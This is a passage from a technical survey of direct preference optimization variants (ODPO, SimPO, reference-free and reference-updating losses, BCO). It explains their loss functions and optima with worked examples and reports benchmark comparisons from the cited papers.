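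### A margin that grows with the quality gap

Amini and colleagues wanted training to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Their method, ODPO, uses the DPO loss with a margin for each pair:

Δ = α log(score of the winner − score of the loser).

The scores come from a classifier or from human ratings, and α is usually 1. With α = 1, the loss simplifies to log(1 + s e^(−d)), where s is the difference in scores, and the weight at the start of training is s/(1 + s). When s is below 1, the margin is negative and the pair starts with less weight than the 0.50 it would have under DPO. A pair with s = 0.1 starts at 0.09, and a pair with s = 2 starts at 0.67. Much of the offset's effect is therefore to reduce the weight of nearly tied pairs.

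Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored negative texts between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2, so two texts with the same sentiment always had a negative margin. They trained with many values of β and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. They then trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity while ODPO nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods had similar results.

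The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used GPT-J 6B and human quality scores on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is distinguishable from an even split.

Two ablations on the film reviews isolate the effect of the margin. The first varied α from 0, which is DPO, to 1, with β fixed at 0.5. Larger values tended to give more positive reviews and a larger KL divergence. Lowering β has a similar effect, so this result alone does not show that the margin is useful. The comparison across many values of β is better evidence. The second ablation compared two formulas for the margin. With the logarithm, models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the plain difference s,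 which is never negative, they needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Both versions did better than DPO overall. The advantage of the logarithm suggests that lowering the margin for near ties matters at least as much as raising it for clear cases.

### One margin for every pair

SimPO uses one margin, γ, for the whole dataset. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x), where |y| is the number of tokens, and it does without a reference policy. The loss is

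L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ).

The size of γ means little without β. For Mistral 7B after ordinary SFT, Meng and colleagues chose γ = 1.6 and β = 2, so the reward gap equals the margin when the preferred response's typical probability per token is e^0.8, or 2.2, times the rejected response's. For the publicly released instruction-tuned version, they chose γ = 0.3 and β = 2.5, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.13.

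They trained the first model on UltraFeedback's answers. For the second, they sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then set γ to zero in both settings.

| | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral after SFT: SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Same, γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% |
| Same, DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% |
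| Released Mistral: SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Same, γ = 0 | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Same, DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% |

In the first setting, the margin accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO. In the second, removing it lowers the score by about as much as the benchmark's noise, and SimPO without a margin still clearly beats DPO. The tuned margin was also much smaller in the second setting, so removing it changed less. Because a margin enlarges every pair's update, a higher learning rate might recover part of the drop in the first setting.

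Meng and colleagues also varied γ. As γ grew, preference accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The preferred responses also became less likely on average, which can happen with this loss as it can with DPO's.

Adding a fixed γ to DPO did not help. The length-corrected win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% in the first setting and from 26.8% to 23.0% in the second. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO already has a margin for each pair, because its loss subtracts β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x) from the corresponding difference for the policy. However, this quantity changes sign if the preference is reversed, and it is negative whenever the reference policy gives y_l a higher probability than y_w. γ, by contrast, always increases the difference required between the preferred and rejected responses.

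Other researchers have found γ hard to set. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SimPO as highly sensitive to γ and replaces it with a margin from a second network, trained to tell winning responses from losing ones. This removes the need to tune γ but can lower performance. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the version closest to SimPO scored 2.2 to 4.8 points below a tuned SimPO in three of four settings and 1.6 points above it in the fourth. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) keeps SimPO's loss but adjusts the margin for each pair. On the released Mistral model, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 29.3% to 31.2% and the ArenaHard score from 20.7% to 22.9%.

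Afanasyev and Iov ran SimPO with γ = 0.2 on three small models without tuning γ for each. On ArenaHard, Gemma 3 4B fell from 7.6 after SFT to 0.7, Qwen3 4B fell from 32.1 to 25.8, and Llama 3.2 3B barely changed. They tried only one value of γ, so we can't tell whether the margin caused Gemma's collapse.

SimPO's advantage over DPO may disappear with careful tuning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used one large reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Starting from Llama 3 8B, SimPO beat the SFT model on 71.6% of prompts and DPO beat it on 70.5%, a difference within the error. Starting from the 70B model, DPO was ahead, 81.7% to 79.6%, in single runs.

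### Letting a reward model set the strength

ODPO needs a score for every response, which most preference datasets lack. A reward model trained on the comparisons can supply an estimate, h = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Sun and colleagues use such an estimate as a target: their loss is smallest when the implicit gap equals a multiple of h, so even a pair with a single verdict has a finite optimum. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, instead multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

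L = −w(h) log σ(d), with w(h) = σ(c h)/σ(h) for h > −τ, and w(h) = 1 otherwise.

The number c is above 1 when |h| is below a threshold τ and below 1 when |h| is above it. A positive weight moves the optimum for a pair with conflicting labels, as an additive margin does, but it cannot give a finite optimum to a pair with only one possible winner. For the 75% pair, with h = log 3 and c = 2, the weight is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 when the usual winner wins and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 when it loses. The weighted shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the optimal gap doubles to log 9, about 2.20.

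Rho states that the optimal gap is c times h for all pairs, but its proof covers only pairs with |h| below τ. For the other, clearer pairs, the weight on the unusual verdict is 1, and the appendix's equations give an optimal gap of log[σ(ch)(1 + e^h)]. This is less than h, as intended, but by at most log 2, or about 0.69. If h is 8, even setting c to 0 lowers the optimal gap only to about 7.3.

Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B on 97,712 comparisons of Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash compare responses to 1,000 test prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. Against DPO, the adaptive method won more often than it lost by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of pairs, the difference was 2 to 11 points.

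The ablation compared partial versions of the method with the untrained Qwen model. Plain DPO had a net lead of 42 to 45 points over that model. Weakening only the clear pairs gave a lead of 48 to 52 points, and strengthening only the subtle pairs gave 80 to 83. The full method matched the version that strengthened only the subtle pairs, except when the model always chose its most likely next token, where the full method led by 5.2 points.

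The weights strengthen some subtle pairs but nearly discard others. With c = 4, a pair whose label agrees with the reward model at h = 1 has a weight of 1.34, while one whose label disagrees, at h = −1, has a weight of 0.07. Some of the large gain may therefore come from ignoring labels that disagree with the reward model, and the ablation does not separate this effect from that of the wider target gap.

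The formula for w(h) would also give enormous weights to labels that strongly contradict the reward model, so Rho fixes the weight at 1 for h below −τ. Rho tested this limit by reversing the labels of clear pairs that made up 30% of the data, with a maximum c of 4 and τ = 7. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the limit but stayed close to DPO's with it.

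## Dropping or replacing the reference policy

The DPO loss already contains a margin that differs from pair to pair, and the reference policy supplies it. Regrouping the terms of the loss gives

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − Δ_ref), with Δ_ref = β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Without a reference policy, the reward of each response is β log π_θ alone. When the loss includes a reference policy that favours the winner, Δ_ref is positive, and the trained policy has to favour the winner more strongly than the reference policy does. If the reference policy favours the loser, Δ_ref is negative, and the loss can be low while the trained policy still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner.

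Unlike SimPO's γ, Δ_ref changes sign when the verdict is reversed. Including it in the loss is therefore equivalent to subtracting β log π_ref(y|x) from each response's reward, whichever response won. This amount usually differs between the two responses, so it does not cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, and dropping the reference policy changes the loss's optimum.

Researchers remove the reference policy, π_ref, for two main reasons. Without it, only one model has to be kept in memory during training. Also, π_ref is usually the SFT model, which preference training is supposed to improve, so staying close to it may limit the improvement.

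Like any other margin, Δ_ref affects the weight on each pair's update but not its direction. Without it, the weight is σ(β log π_θ(y_l|x) − β log π_θ(y_w|x)). If training on the rice prompt starts from π_ref, this weight starts at two thirds when B wins and one third when A wins. In DPO, every pair starts at one half.

Real responses can produce much more extreme weights. Suppose one response has 300 tokens and the other has 200, and both average a log-probability of −1 per token. The longer response's total log-probability is then 100 lower. With β = 0.1 and no reference policy, the pair's weight is 0.99995 if the longer response won and 0.00005 if the shorter one did. Training would therefore make long responses more likely even if raters chose the longer one only half the time.

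### The optimum without a reference policy

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the loss without π_ref corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In that setting, the policy maximises E[r] + βH(π), so it earns reward while staying as spread out as possible. The proof follows the one for DPO. Define

q(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z₀(x), with Z₀(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/β).

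Solving for the reward gives r = β log q + β log Z₀(x). Putting this into the objective gives

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) − β log π(y|x)] = β log Z₀(x) − β KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy is q. The reward is β log q(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves the loss −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)). Liu and colleagues also show that this form loses no generality, because subtracting β log Z₀(x) from any reward gives an equivalent reward of the form β log π.

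| | With π_ref | Without π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) | E[r] + βH(π) |
| Optimal policy | proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) | proportional to exp(r/β) |
| Optimal odds when a share p prefers the first response | (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × reference odds | (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) |
| Rice prompt: probability of B | 0.50 | 0.80 |

These optima assume comparisons between all possible responses, and the optimum without π_ref also needs a length limit. A real dataset has about one pair per prompt, and training normally starts from the SFT model, so the SFT model still influences the result even when the loss does not contain it.

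### When the reference policy overrides a majority

The formula for the odds implies that DPO can favour the response that most raters rejected. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for a prompt with two responses. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the first response, β is 1, and the reference policy makes the first response half as likely as the second. The raters contribute a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the optimal odds are 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The policy gives the majority's choice a probability of only 0.43, although that response has the higher implicit reward. With β = 0.1, the raters' factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the odds are about 29. The policy favours the majority's choice whenever β is below 0.585, and without a reference policy it would do so for every β.

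Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast this with KTO, whose update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. The comparison is uneven because it sets an update of KTO against the optimum of DPO. In this example, DPO training also raises the odds of the majority's choice, from 0.5 to 0.75, but it stops before that choice becomes the more likely one.

A small β gives the majority's preference less protection from the reference policy when responses are long. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority adds 4.05 to the log-odds of the preferred response. If both responses have 200 tokens, an average difference of just over 0.02 per token in the reference policy's log-probabilities cancels that. But the order of two probabilities is a poor guide to quality. Any particular long answer is improbable because the same content can be worded in many ways, and users see sampled answers rather than the relative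 probabilities of two fixed texts.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to the fixed reference policy on other grounds. Suppose the reference policy is already optimal for some prompts and poor for others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, training with any of a broad family of losses that includes DPO cannot improve the policy on the second group without making it worse on the first. For example, suppose raters prefer B to A two to one and the reference policy already produces B twice as often as A. With β = 0.5, DPO's optimum makes B eight times as likely as A. Removing π_ref from the loss and setting β = 1 would keep the ratio at two to one. Whether DPO's change is a fault depends on the goal, since a developer who wants the model to give the more popular answer most of the time would welcome it.

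*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the reference term conditionally, a compromise between keeping it and dropping it. One possible rule would use Δ_ref when it is positive and replace it with zero otherwise. For the rice prompt, the optimal probability of B would then be 0.72, between DPO's 0.50 and the 0.80 of the loss without a reference policy.

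### Experiments with weaker, missing and stronger references

Liu and colleagues tested the reference policy's role with two 7B SFT models, one based on Mistral and one, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback for up to three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They compared the models' answers with GPT-4's using AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. The table gives the scores for different values of β. For Mistral, it also shows how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probability each ranked a validation pair correctly.

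| β | Mistral: score | Implicit reward correct | Probability correct | Tulu 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate text |

The best values were a tenth to a fifth of the 0.1 that developers of earlier models had used. Quality dropped sharply just below the best value. Qwen2 1.5B also did best at 0.02, but its scores varied irregularly between 4.75 and 5.89, so that optimum is less certain.

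At β = 0.1, the Mistral policy's probabilities ranked pairs no better than chance, although its implicit reward ranked 72% of them correctly. The difference is due to Δ_ref, because the policy moved in the right direction on most pairs without reversing the SFT model's order. Lowering β to 0.005 reversed the order on many more pairs but also made the answers worse.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. With a smaller β, the trained model's probabilities for a small set of tokens moved far from the reference policy's. A log-probability difference of −10, for instance, means a token is about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, so the answers became longer. A penalty on the probability of the whole response does not prevent large changes to single tokens.

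They then trained the Mistral model with two other rewards. One was β log π_θ(y|x), with no reference policy. The other was β log p_θ(x|y), a measure of how well the response predicts the prompt. By Bayes' theorem,

p_θ(x|y) = π_θ(y|x) p(x)/p(y).

The factor p(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair. This leaves the DPO loss with p(y) as the reference policy, where p(y) is the probability that the SFT model gives the response without seeing the prompt. The value of β reported for each reward is the one that scored best.

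| Reward | Best β | Score | Probability correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference policy | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Prior probability as reference | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

DPO scored highest. Without a reference policy, the model more often gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, but it wrote responses about twice as long as DPO's. Asked for a Somali flatbread recipe, it added a list of toppings and six ways to combine them. The prior probability limited length almost as well as π_ref did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from correcting for how likely a text is regardless of the prompt. The two alternatives scored too closely to rank.

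The best β of 100 for the loss without a reference policy looks strange next to DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps to prevent degenerate text. The theoretical optimum cannot explain the result, because exp(r/100) is nearly the same for every response, and a policy that reached this optimum would write almost random text. The shape of the loss offers a better explanation. For a very large β, the loss divided by β is close to

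max(0, log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)).

A pair stops contributing as soon as the winner is slightly more likely than the loser, which limits how far training can go. Pairs in which the longer response won usually start with the winner less likely than the loser and contribute the most, which would also help explain the long answers.

The last set of experiments replaced the reference policy with a stronger model. One was an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which scored 20.55 on the same benchmark, and the other was Llama 3 70B, which scored 34.40. These are the best scores over several values of β:

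| Trained model | Its own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

When the reference differs from the starting model, Δ_ref no longer equals the trained model's initial gap. If the reference is a stronger model, the trained model has to favour each winner more strongly than the reference does, so the margin transfers some of the stronger model's preferences. In both cases where using a stronger reference helped, the best β was 1, far above the best values for the usual reference policy.

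Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the trained model. Mistral gained four points from a reference built on the same base. Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 with Llama 3 may be noise. Those two models also use different tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens. Similarity is a plausible explanation, but four combinations are too few to establish it. Liu and colleagues also trained the Mistral SFT model again with the best DPO model as its reference. The resulting model scored 16.75, half a point above that reference.

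Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a similar test with KTO, which compares each response's log-ratio with the policy's average log-ratio. If π_ref gives every response the same probability, the π_ref term is the same in both quantities and cancels. This leaves log π_θ(y|x) + H(π_θ), which requires only one model. (They print a minus sign before the entropy, but the usual definition of entropy gives a plus.) They trained the same Mistral SFT model for one pass through UltraFeedback.

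| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | TydiQA (multilingual questions) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO without π_ref | 47.5 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 35.7 |

Removing π_ref lowered KTO's scores by about one point on average and by six on GSM8K. The result also depended on giving desirable responses a weight of 1.75, since weights of 1.5 and 2 lowered scores by several points on two of the tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO without π_ref strictly outperforms ORPO, another method without a reference policy, but ORPO scored higher on TydiQA and tied on a programming test. They generally used β = 0.1 for DPO, which Liu and colleagues found to be too high for this model, so the comparison with DPO may favor KTO.

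### Updating the reference policy during training

A developer can also keep the reference term but update the reference policy toward the trained one during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, test two kinds of update. A soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every step, with weight α on the trained model. A hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps.

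If training reached its optimum before each hard update, the updates would have the same effect as lowering β. The first round would give π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), and a second round with π₁ as the reference would give π₂ ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β), which is the optimum of a single round with β/2. For the rice prompt, the probability of B would be 0.50 after the first round and 0.80 after the second. DPO with β = 0.25 would reach 0.80 in one round.

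In practice, training does not reach the optimum between updates, so the result also depends on the steps taken along the way. A hard update resets all implicit rewards to zero and every pair's weight to one half, even for pairs the model already ranks well. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this helps because the DPO loss flattens as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. If the probabilities of both responses have begun to fall, training then has little chance to reverse the fall. If the reference were updated after every step, each pair's weight would stay at one half however well the model ranked the pair.

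Their results on summaries of Reddit posts show that updates can be too fast. They trained Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of ordinary DPO. With hard updates at τ = 64, the model won 30% of comparisons and lost 60%, while at τ = 512 it won 47% and lost 42%. Soft updates with α = 0.8 did worst, winning 19% and losing 75%. Across three sizes of Pythia and two datasets, hard updates with τ = 512 won more often than they lost in five of six cases, while soft updates with α = 0.6 did so in only three.

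The gains were much larger with Llama 3 8B, even though the updates were fast, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. After SFT and training on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 18.2 for DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones, each with a standard error of 0.8. On ArenaHard, the scores were 15.9, 21.3 and 20.2. Starting from the released instruction-tuned model, the gains were only about three points on AlpacaEval 2, and hard updates gave no gain on ArenaHard. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper, whose setup they replicated, so small differences between the runs may account for part of the gains.

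To separate the effect of updating the reference policy from that of lowering β, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with several values of β and measured how far each model moved from the SFT model. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Close to the SFT model, standard DPO and the versions that update the reference policy had similar ratings. Further away, standard DPO's ratings fell, while the updating versions reached a higher peak. This is evidence that updating has an effect that lowering β does not, although it comes from one small model and one automatic judge.

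Sun and colleagues updated the reference policy between complete rounds of training and sampled new responses each time. In their strongest setup, which used a 70B model, the win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts was 85.5% after one round and 93.8% after three. The training data and the reference policy changed together, so these results don't separate their effects.

### Why some methods without a reference beat DPO

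SimPO and ORPO both drop π_ref, and both outperformed DPO in the papers that introduced them. Three differences from Liu and colleagues' experiment might explain these results: how well the DPO baseline was tuned, SimPO's division by length, and ORPO's imitation term.

The value of β can account for ORPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO's published score with a Mistral model is 14.7. Zephyr, an earlier DPO model trained with β at 0.1, scores 13.42, and Liu and colleagues' own DPO model with the same β scores 14.03. When Liu and colleagues lower β to 0.01, DPO's score rises to 16.25, above ORPO's. However, they did not retune ORPO, so this comparison favours DPO.

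Tuning β does not remove SimPO's lead on the same benchmark. Meng and colleagues reported 21.5 for SimPO on a similar Mistral model, well above 16.25. Part of that lead came from the margin γ, but SimPO still scored 16.8 with γ at zero. Liu and colleagues' loss without π_ref scored 12.84. Apart from the settings, SimPO without the margin differs from that loss mainly in dividing each log-probability by the response's length, since neither uses a reference policy.

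In the earlier example, both responses had an average log-probability of −1 per token, so SimPO gives them equal rewards, and with γ at zero the pair starts with a weight of one half, as in DPO. Dividing by length removes the large differences that arise only because one response is longer, as subtracting log π_ref does in DPO. Length normalisation can therefore replace part of the reference term, but it does not correct for responses whose tokens are unusually predictable.

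It also breaks the link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. If comparisons covered all responses, a perfect fit with γ at zero would require (β/|y|) log π(y|x) = r(x, y) − c(x), or

π(y|x) = exp(|y| (r(x, y) − c(x))/β),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding h(x) to the reward only adds h(x) to c(x), so a prompt term still has no effect. But length now multiplies the reward, which does not happen in the optimum of any objective with a fixed KL penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) accordingly calls SimPO's reward a heuristic. Sun and colleagues describe SimPO with γ = 0 as DPO with a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length. This is only an analogy, because a reference policy would subtract a multiple of the length from the log-probability, whereas SimPO divides by it.

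ORPO's loss, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, write it, is

L = −log p_θ(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log(o_θ(y_w|x)/o_θ(y_l|x))), with o = p/(1 − p).

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, and the second ranks the two responses by their odds. The SFT term depends on the preferred response's actual probability, not just on a difference. In the earlier comparison of policies that gave B a probability of 0.4 or 0.004, the DPO loss was the same for both. When B wins, the SFT term is 0.92 for the first policy and 5.52 for the second.

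The imitation term also moves the optimum. For the original two-response rice prompt, B wins two thirds of the time, so training only to imitate the winners would give B a probability of 0.67. The pairwise loss without π_ref gives 0.80 at β = 0.5, and adding the imitation term with equal weight lowers this to 0.70.

Imitation terms are older than ORPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that rank responses without a reference policy and add an SFT loss on a good response. SLIME, by Afanasyev and Iov, adds such a loss and also penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response. Afanasyev and Iov report that SLIME outperformed both DPO and SimPO across three small models. But SLIME changes several things at once, and they used a single setting of each baseline for all three models.

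*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, using a 1.5B model trained with five random seeds per method.

| Method | Reference policy | Imitation term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | no | yes | 53.9% |
| CPO | no | yes | 51.4% |
| DPO | yes | no | 49.8% |
| AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO | no | no | 41.7% |
| SimPO | no | no | 38.2% |

The two methods that imitate the preferred response matched or exceeded DPO, and the two that do not fell well below it. Only SimPO's difference from DPO remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern supports imitation as an explanation, at least for mathematics, where a small loss of fluency or accuracy in one step can make the answer wrong.

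Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that imitation helps most when the preferred responses are very good. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. After SFT on both kinds of text, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 68.5% of comparisons and ORPO's in 57.0%. When they instead trained on pairs about news in which a larger model had written every preferred summary, ORPO's win rate was 82.4% and DPO's was 78.5%. SFT on the larger model's summaries, without any preference training, did slightly better, at 83.4%.

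When researchers tune SimPO on the same data as DPO, its advantage largely disappears. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8B model on pairs in which a 3B model's answer counted as better than a 1.5B model's. It tried four settings of β and γ for SimPO and two dataset sizes. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks and DPO 63.4, both well above the SFT model's 57.2. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, on which SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1, and SimPO was ahead on four of the others. Sun and colleagues found the two methods almost level on prompts like those used in training. On AlpacaEval prompts, the 8B model won 72.0% of comparisons with the SFT model when trained with SimPO and 71.6% with DPO. With the 70B model, DPO led by 82.2% to 77.0%, in single runs.

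*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a case where removing the reference policy did help. After SFT and training on UltraFeedback, one 8B model reached a preference accuracy of 51.2% with SimPO and 48.0% with DPO, averaged over five seeds. With another 8B model, all the methods scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. The paper attributes the first result to an outdated reference policy, and the second to a strong SFT model that changes little during training. This explanation would fit the gains from updating the reference policy. But all these accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about which method produces better answers.

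## BCO: choosing the zero of a thumbs-up classifier

Users of a chat service rarely compare two answers, but many press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one. DPO cannot use such a rating, because its loss needs a winner and a loser for the same prompt. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as classification. Their method, BCO, trains the implicit reward r̂ to separate the two kinds of response:

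L = E₊[−log σ(r̂ − δ)] + E₋[−log σ(δ − r̂)].

E₊ is the average over thumbs-up responses and E₋ the average over thumbs-down responses. The reference point δ is the implicit reward at which the predicted thumbs-up rate is one half. Training raises the implicit reward r̂ of a thumbs-up response with weight σ(δ − r̂) and lowers that of a thumbs-down response with weight σ(r̂ − δ), so a smaller δ reduces the first weight and increases the second.

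### A bound for every choice of δ

Jung and colleagues justify the loss by its relation to DPO. Take a thumbs-up response with implicit reward r_w and a thumbs-down response to the same prompt with implicit reward r_l, and let d = r_w − r_l. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the two BCO terms add up to

log[(1 + e^(−(r_w − δ)))(1 + e^(r_l − δ))]

= log[1 + e^(−d) + e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ)].

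The DPO loss for the same pair is log[1 + e^(−d)]. The two extra terms are positive, so the BCO loss is larger than the DPO loss for every δ.

Jung and colleagues call the sum of the extra terms, exp(−(r_w − δ)) + exp(r_l − δ), the error term, and choose δ to make it small. Their product is e^(−d) for any δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The terms are equal when r_w − δ = δ − r_l, so the best δ is the midpoint (r_w + r_l)/2, where the error term is 2e^(−d/2).

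Single ratings don't come in pairs, so BCO uses averages over the data instead:

δ = ½(E₊[r̂] + E₋[r̂]).

To keep δ steady, Jung and colleagues compute it as an exponential moving average, which mixes a little of each new batch's value into the previous average.

The midpoint has a consequence that they do not draw. With δ at the midpoint of a pair, the expression inside the logarithm becomes (1 + e^(−d/2))², so the BCO loss is −2 log σ(d/2). This is exactly twice the DPO loss with β halved. If every pair had its own midpoint, BCO would therefore be a pairwise loss, and the reward level would cancel as it does in DPO. The earlier high and low policies for the rice prompt, which give the preferred response B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004, illustrate this. Suppose B has a thumbs-up and A a thumbs-down:

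| Loss | High policy | Low policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| BCO with δ = 0 | 1.10 | 1.89 |
| BCO with δ at the midpoint | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The two losses can differ substantially even when the error term is small. At a gap of 4, the DPO loss is 0.018 and the midpoint BCO loss is 0.25. The weights on the update are 0.018 and 0.12, so pairs that barely affect the DPO update still contribute to the BCO update. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound need not minimise the DPO loss.

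### How δ moves the optimum

The bound holds for every δ, but the best policy depends on δ. Jung and colleagues do not calculate the difference, but a prompt with two responses shows it. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half and β is 1. Suppose also that raters judge both responses equally often, giving the better one a thumbs-up 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time.

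Taken alone, each response's loss is smallest when r̂ − δ equals the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which are log 3 = 1.10 for the better response and −1.10 for the other. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(log-odds(y) + δ).

With δ = 0, this would multiply the two reference probabilities by 3 and 1/3, for a total of 1.5 + 0.167 = 1.667. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so the policy has to compromise. Let p be the probability of the better response. The implicit rewards are log 2p and log 2(1 − p), and setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

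(σ(log 2p) − 0.75)/p = (σ(log 2(1 − p)) − 0.25)/(1 − p).

The solution is p = 0.851.

The conflict disappears if e^δ = 1/1.667, which gives δ = −0.511. The multipliers are then 1.8 and 0.2, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and both responses fit their ratings exactly. The total 1.667 is the partition function Z for rewards equal to the log-odds, so this δ is −β log Z. It is also the midpoint of the implicit rewards at the optimum, log 1.8 = 0.588 and log 0.2 = −1.609. The midpoint and −β log Z are equal here because the two log-odds average zero.

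| δ | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.511 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.94 |

BCO can be used without knowing the right value of δ in advance. If δ follows the midpoint during training, the derivative of the loss is (σ(d/2) − 0.75)/(p(1 − p)). This is zero only when the gap d is 2 log 3, which corresponds to p = 0.90.

The Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 when the rewards equal the log-odds. DPO would learn the same probabilities from pairs of independent ratings in which one response got a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. In such pairs, the odds that the better response got the thumbs-up are 0.75 × 0.75 to 0.25 × 0.25, or nine to one.

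BCO and DPO have different optima, however, if the ratings started out as comparisons. Suppose raters compare the two responses directly and prefer the better one 75% of the time. DPO's optimum is then 0.75. If a developer relabels every winner as a thumbs-up and every loser as a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rates are again 75% and 25%, and BCO's optimum is 0.90, as the halved β in the midpoint loss implies.

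### When probability can go elsewhere

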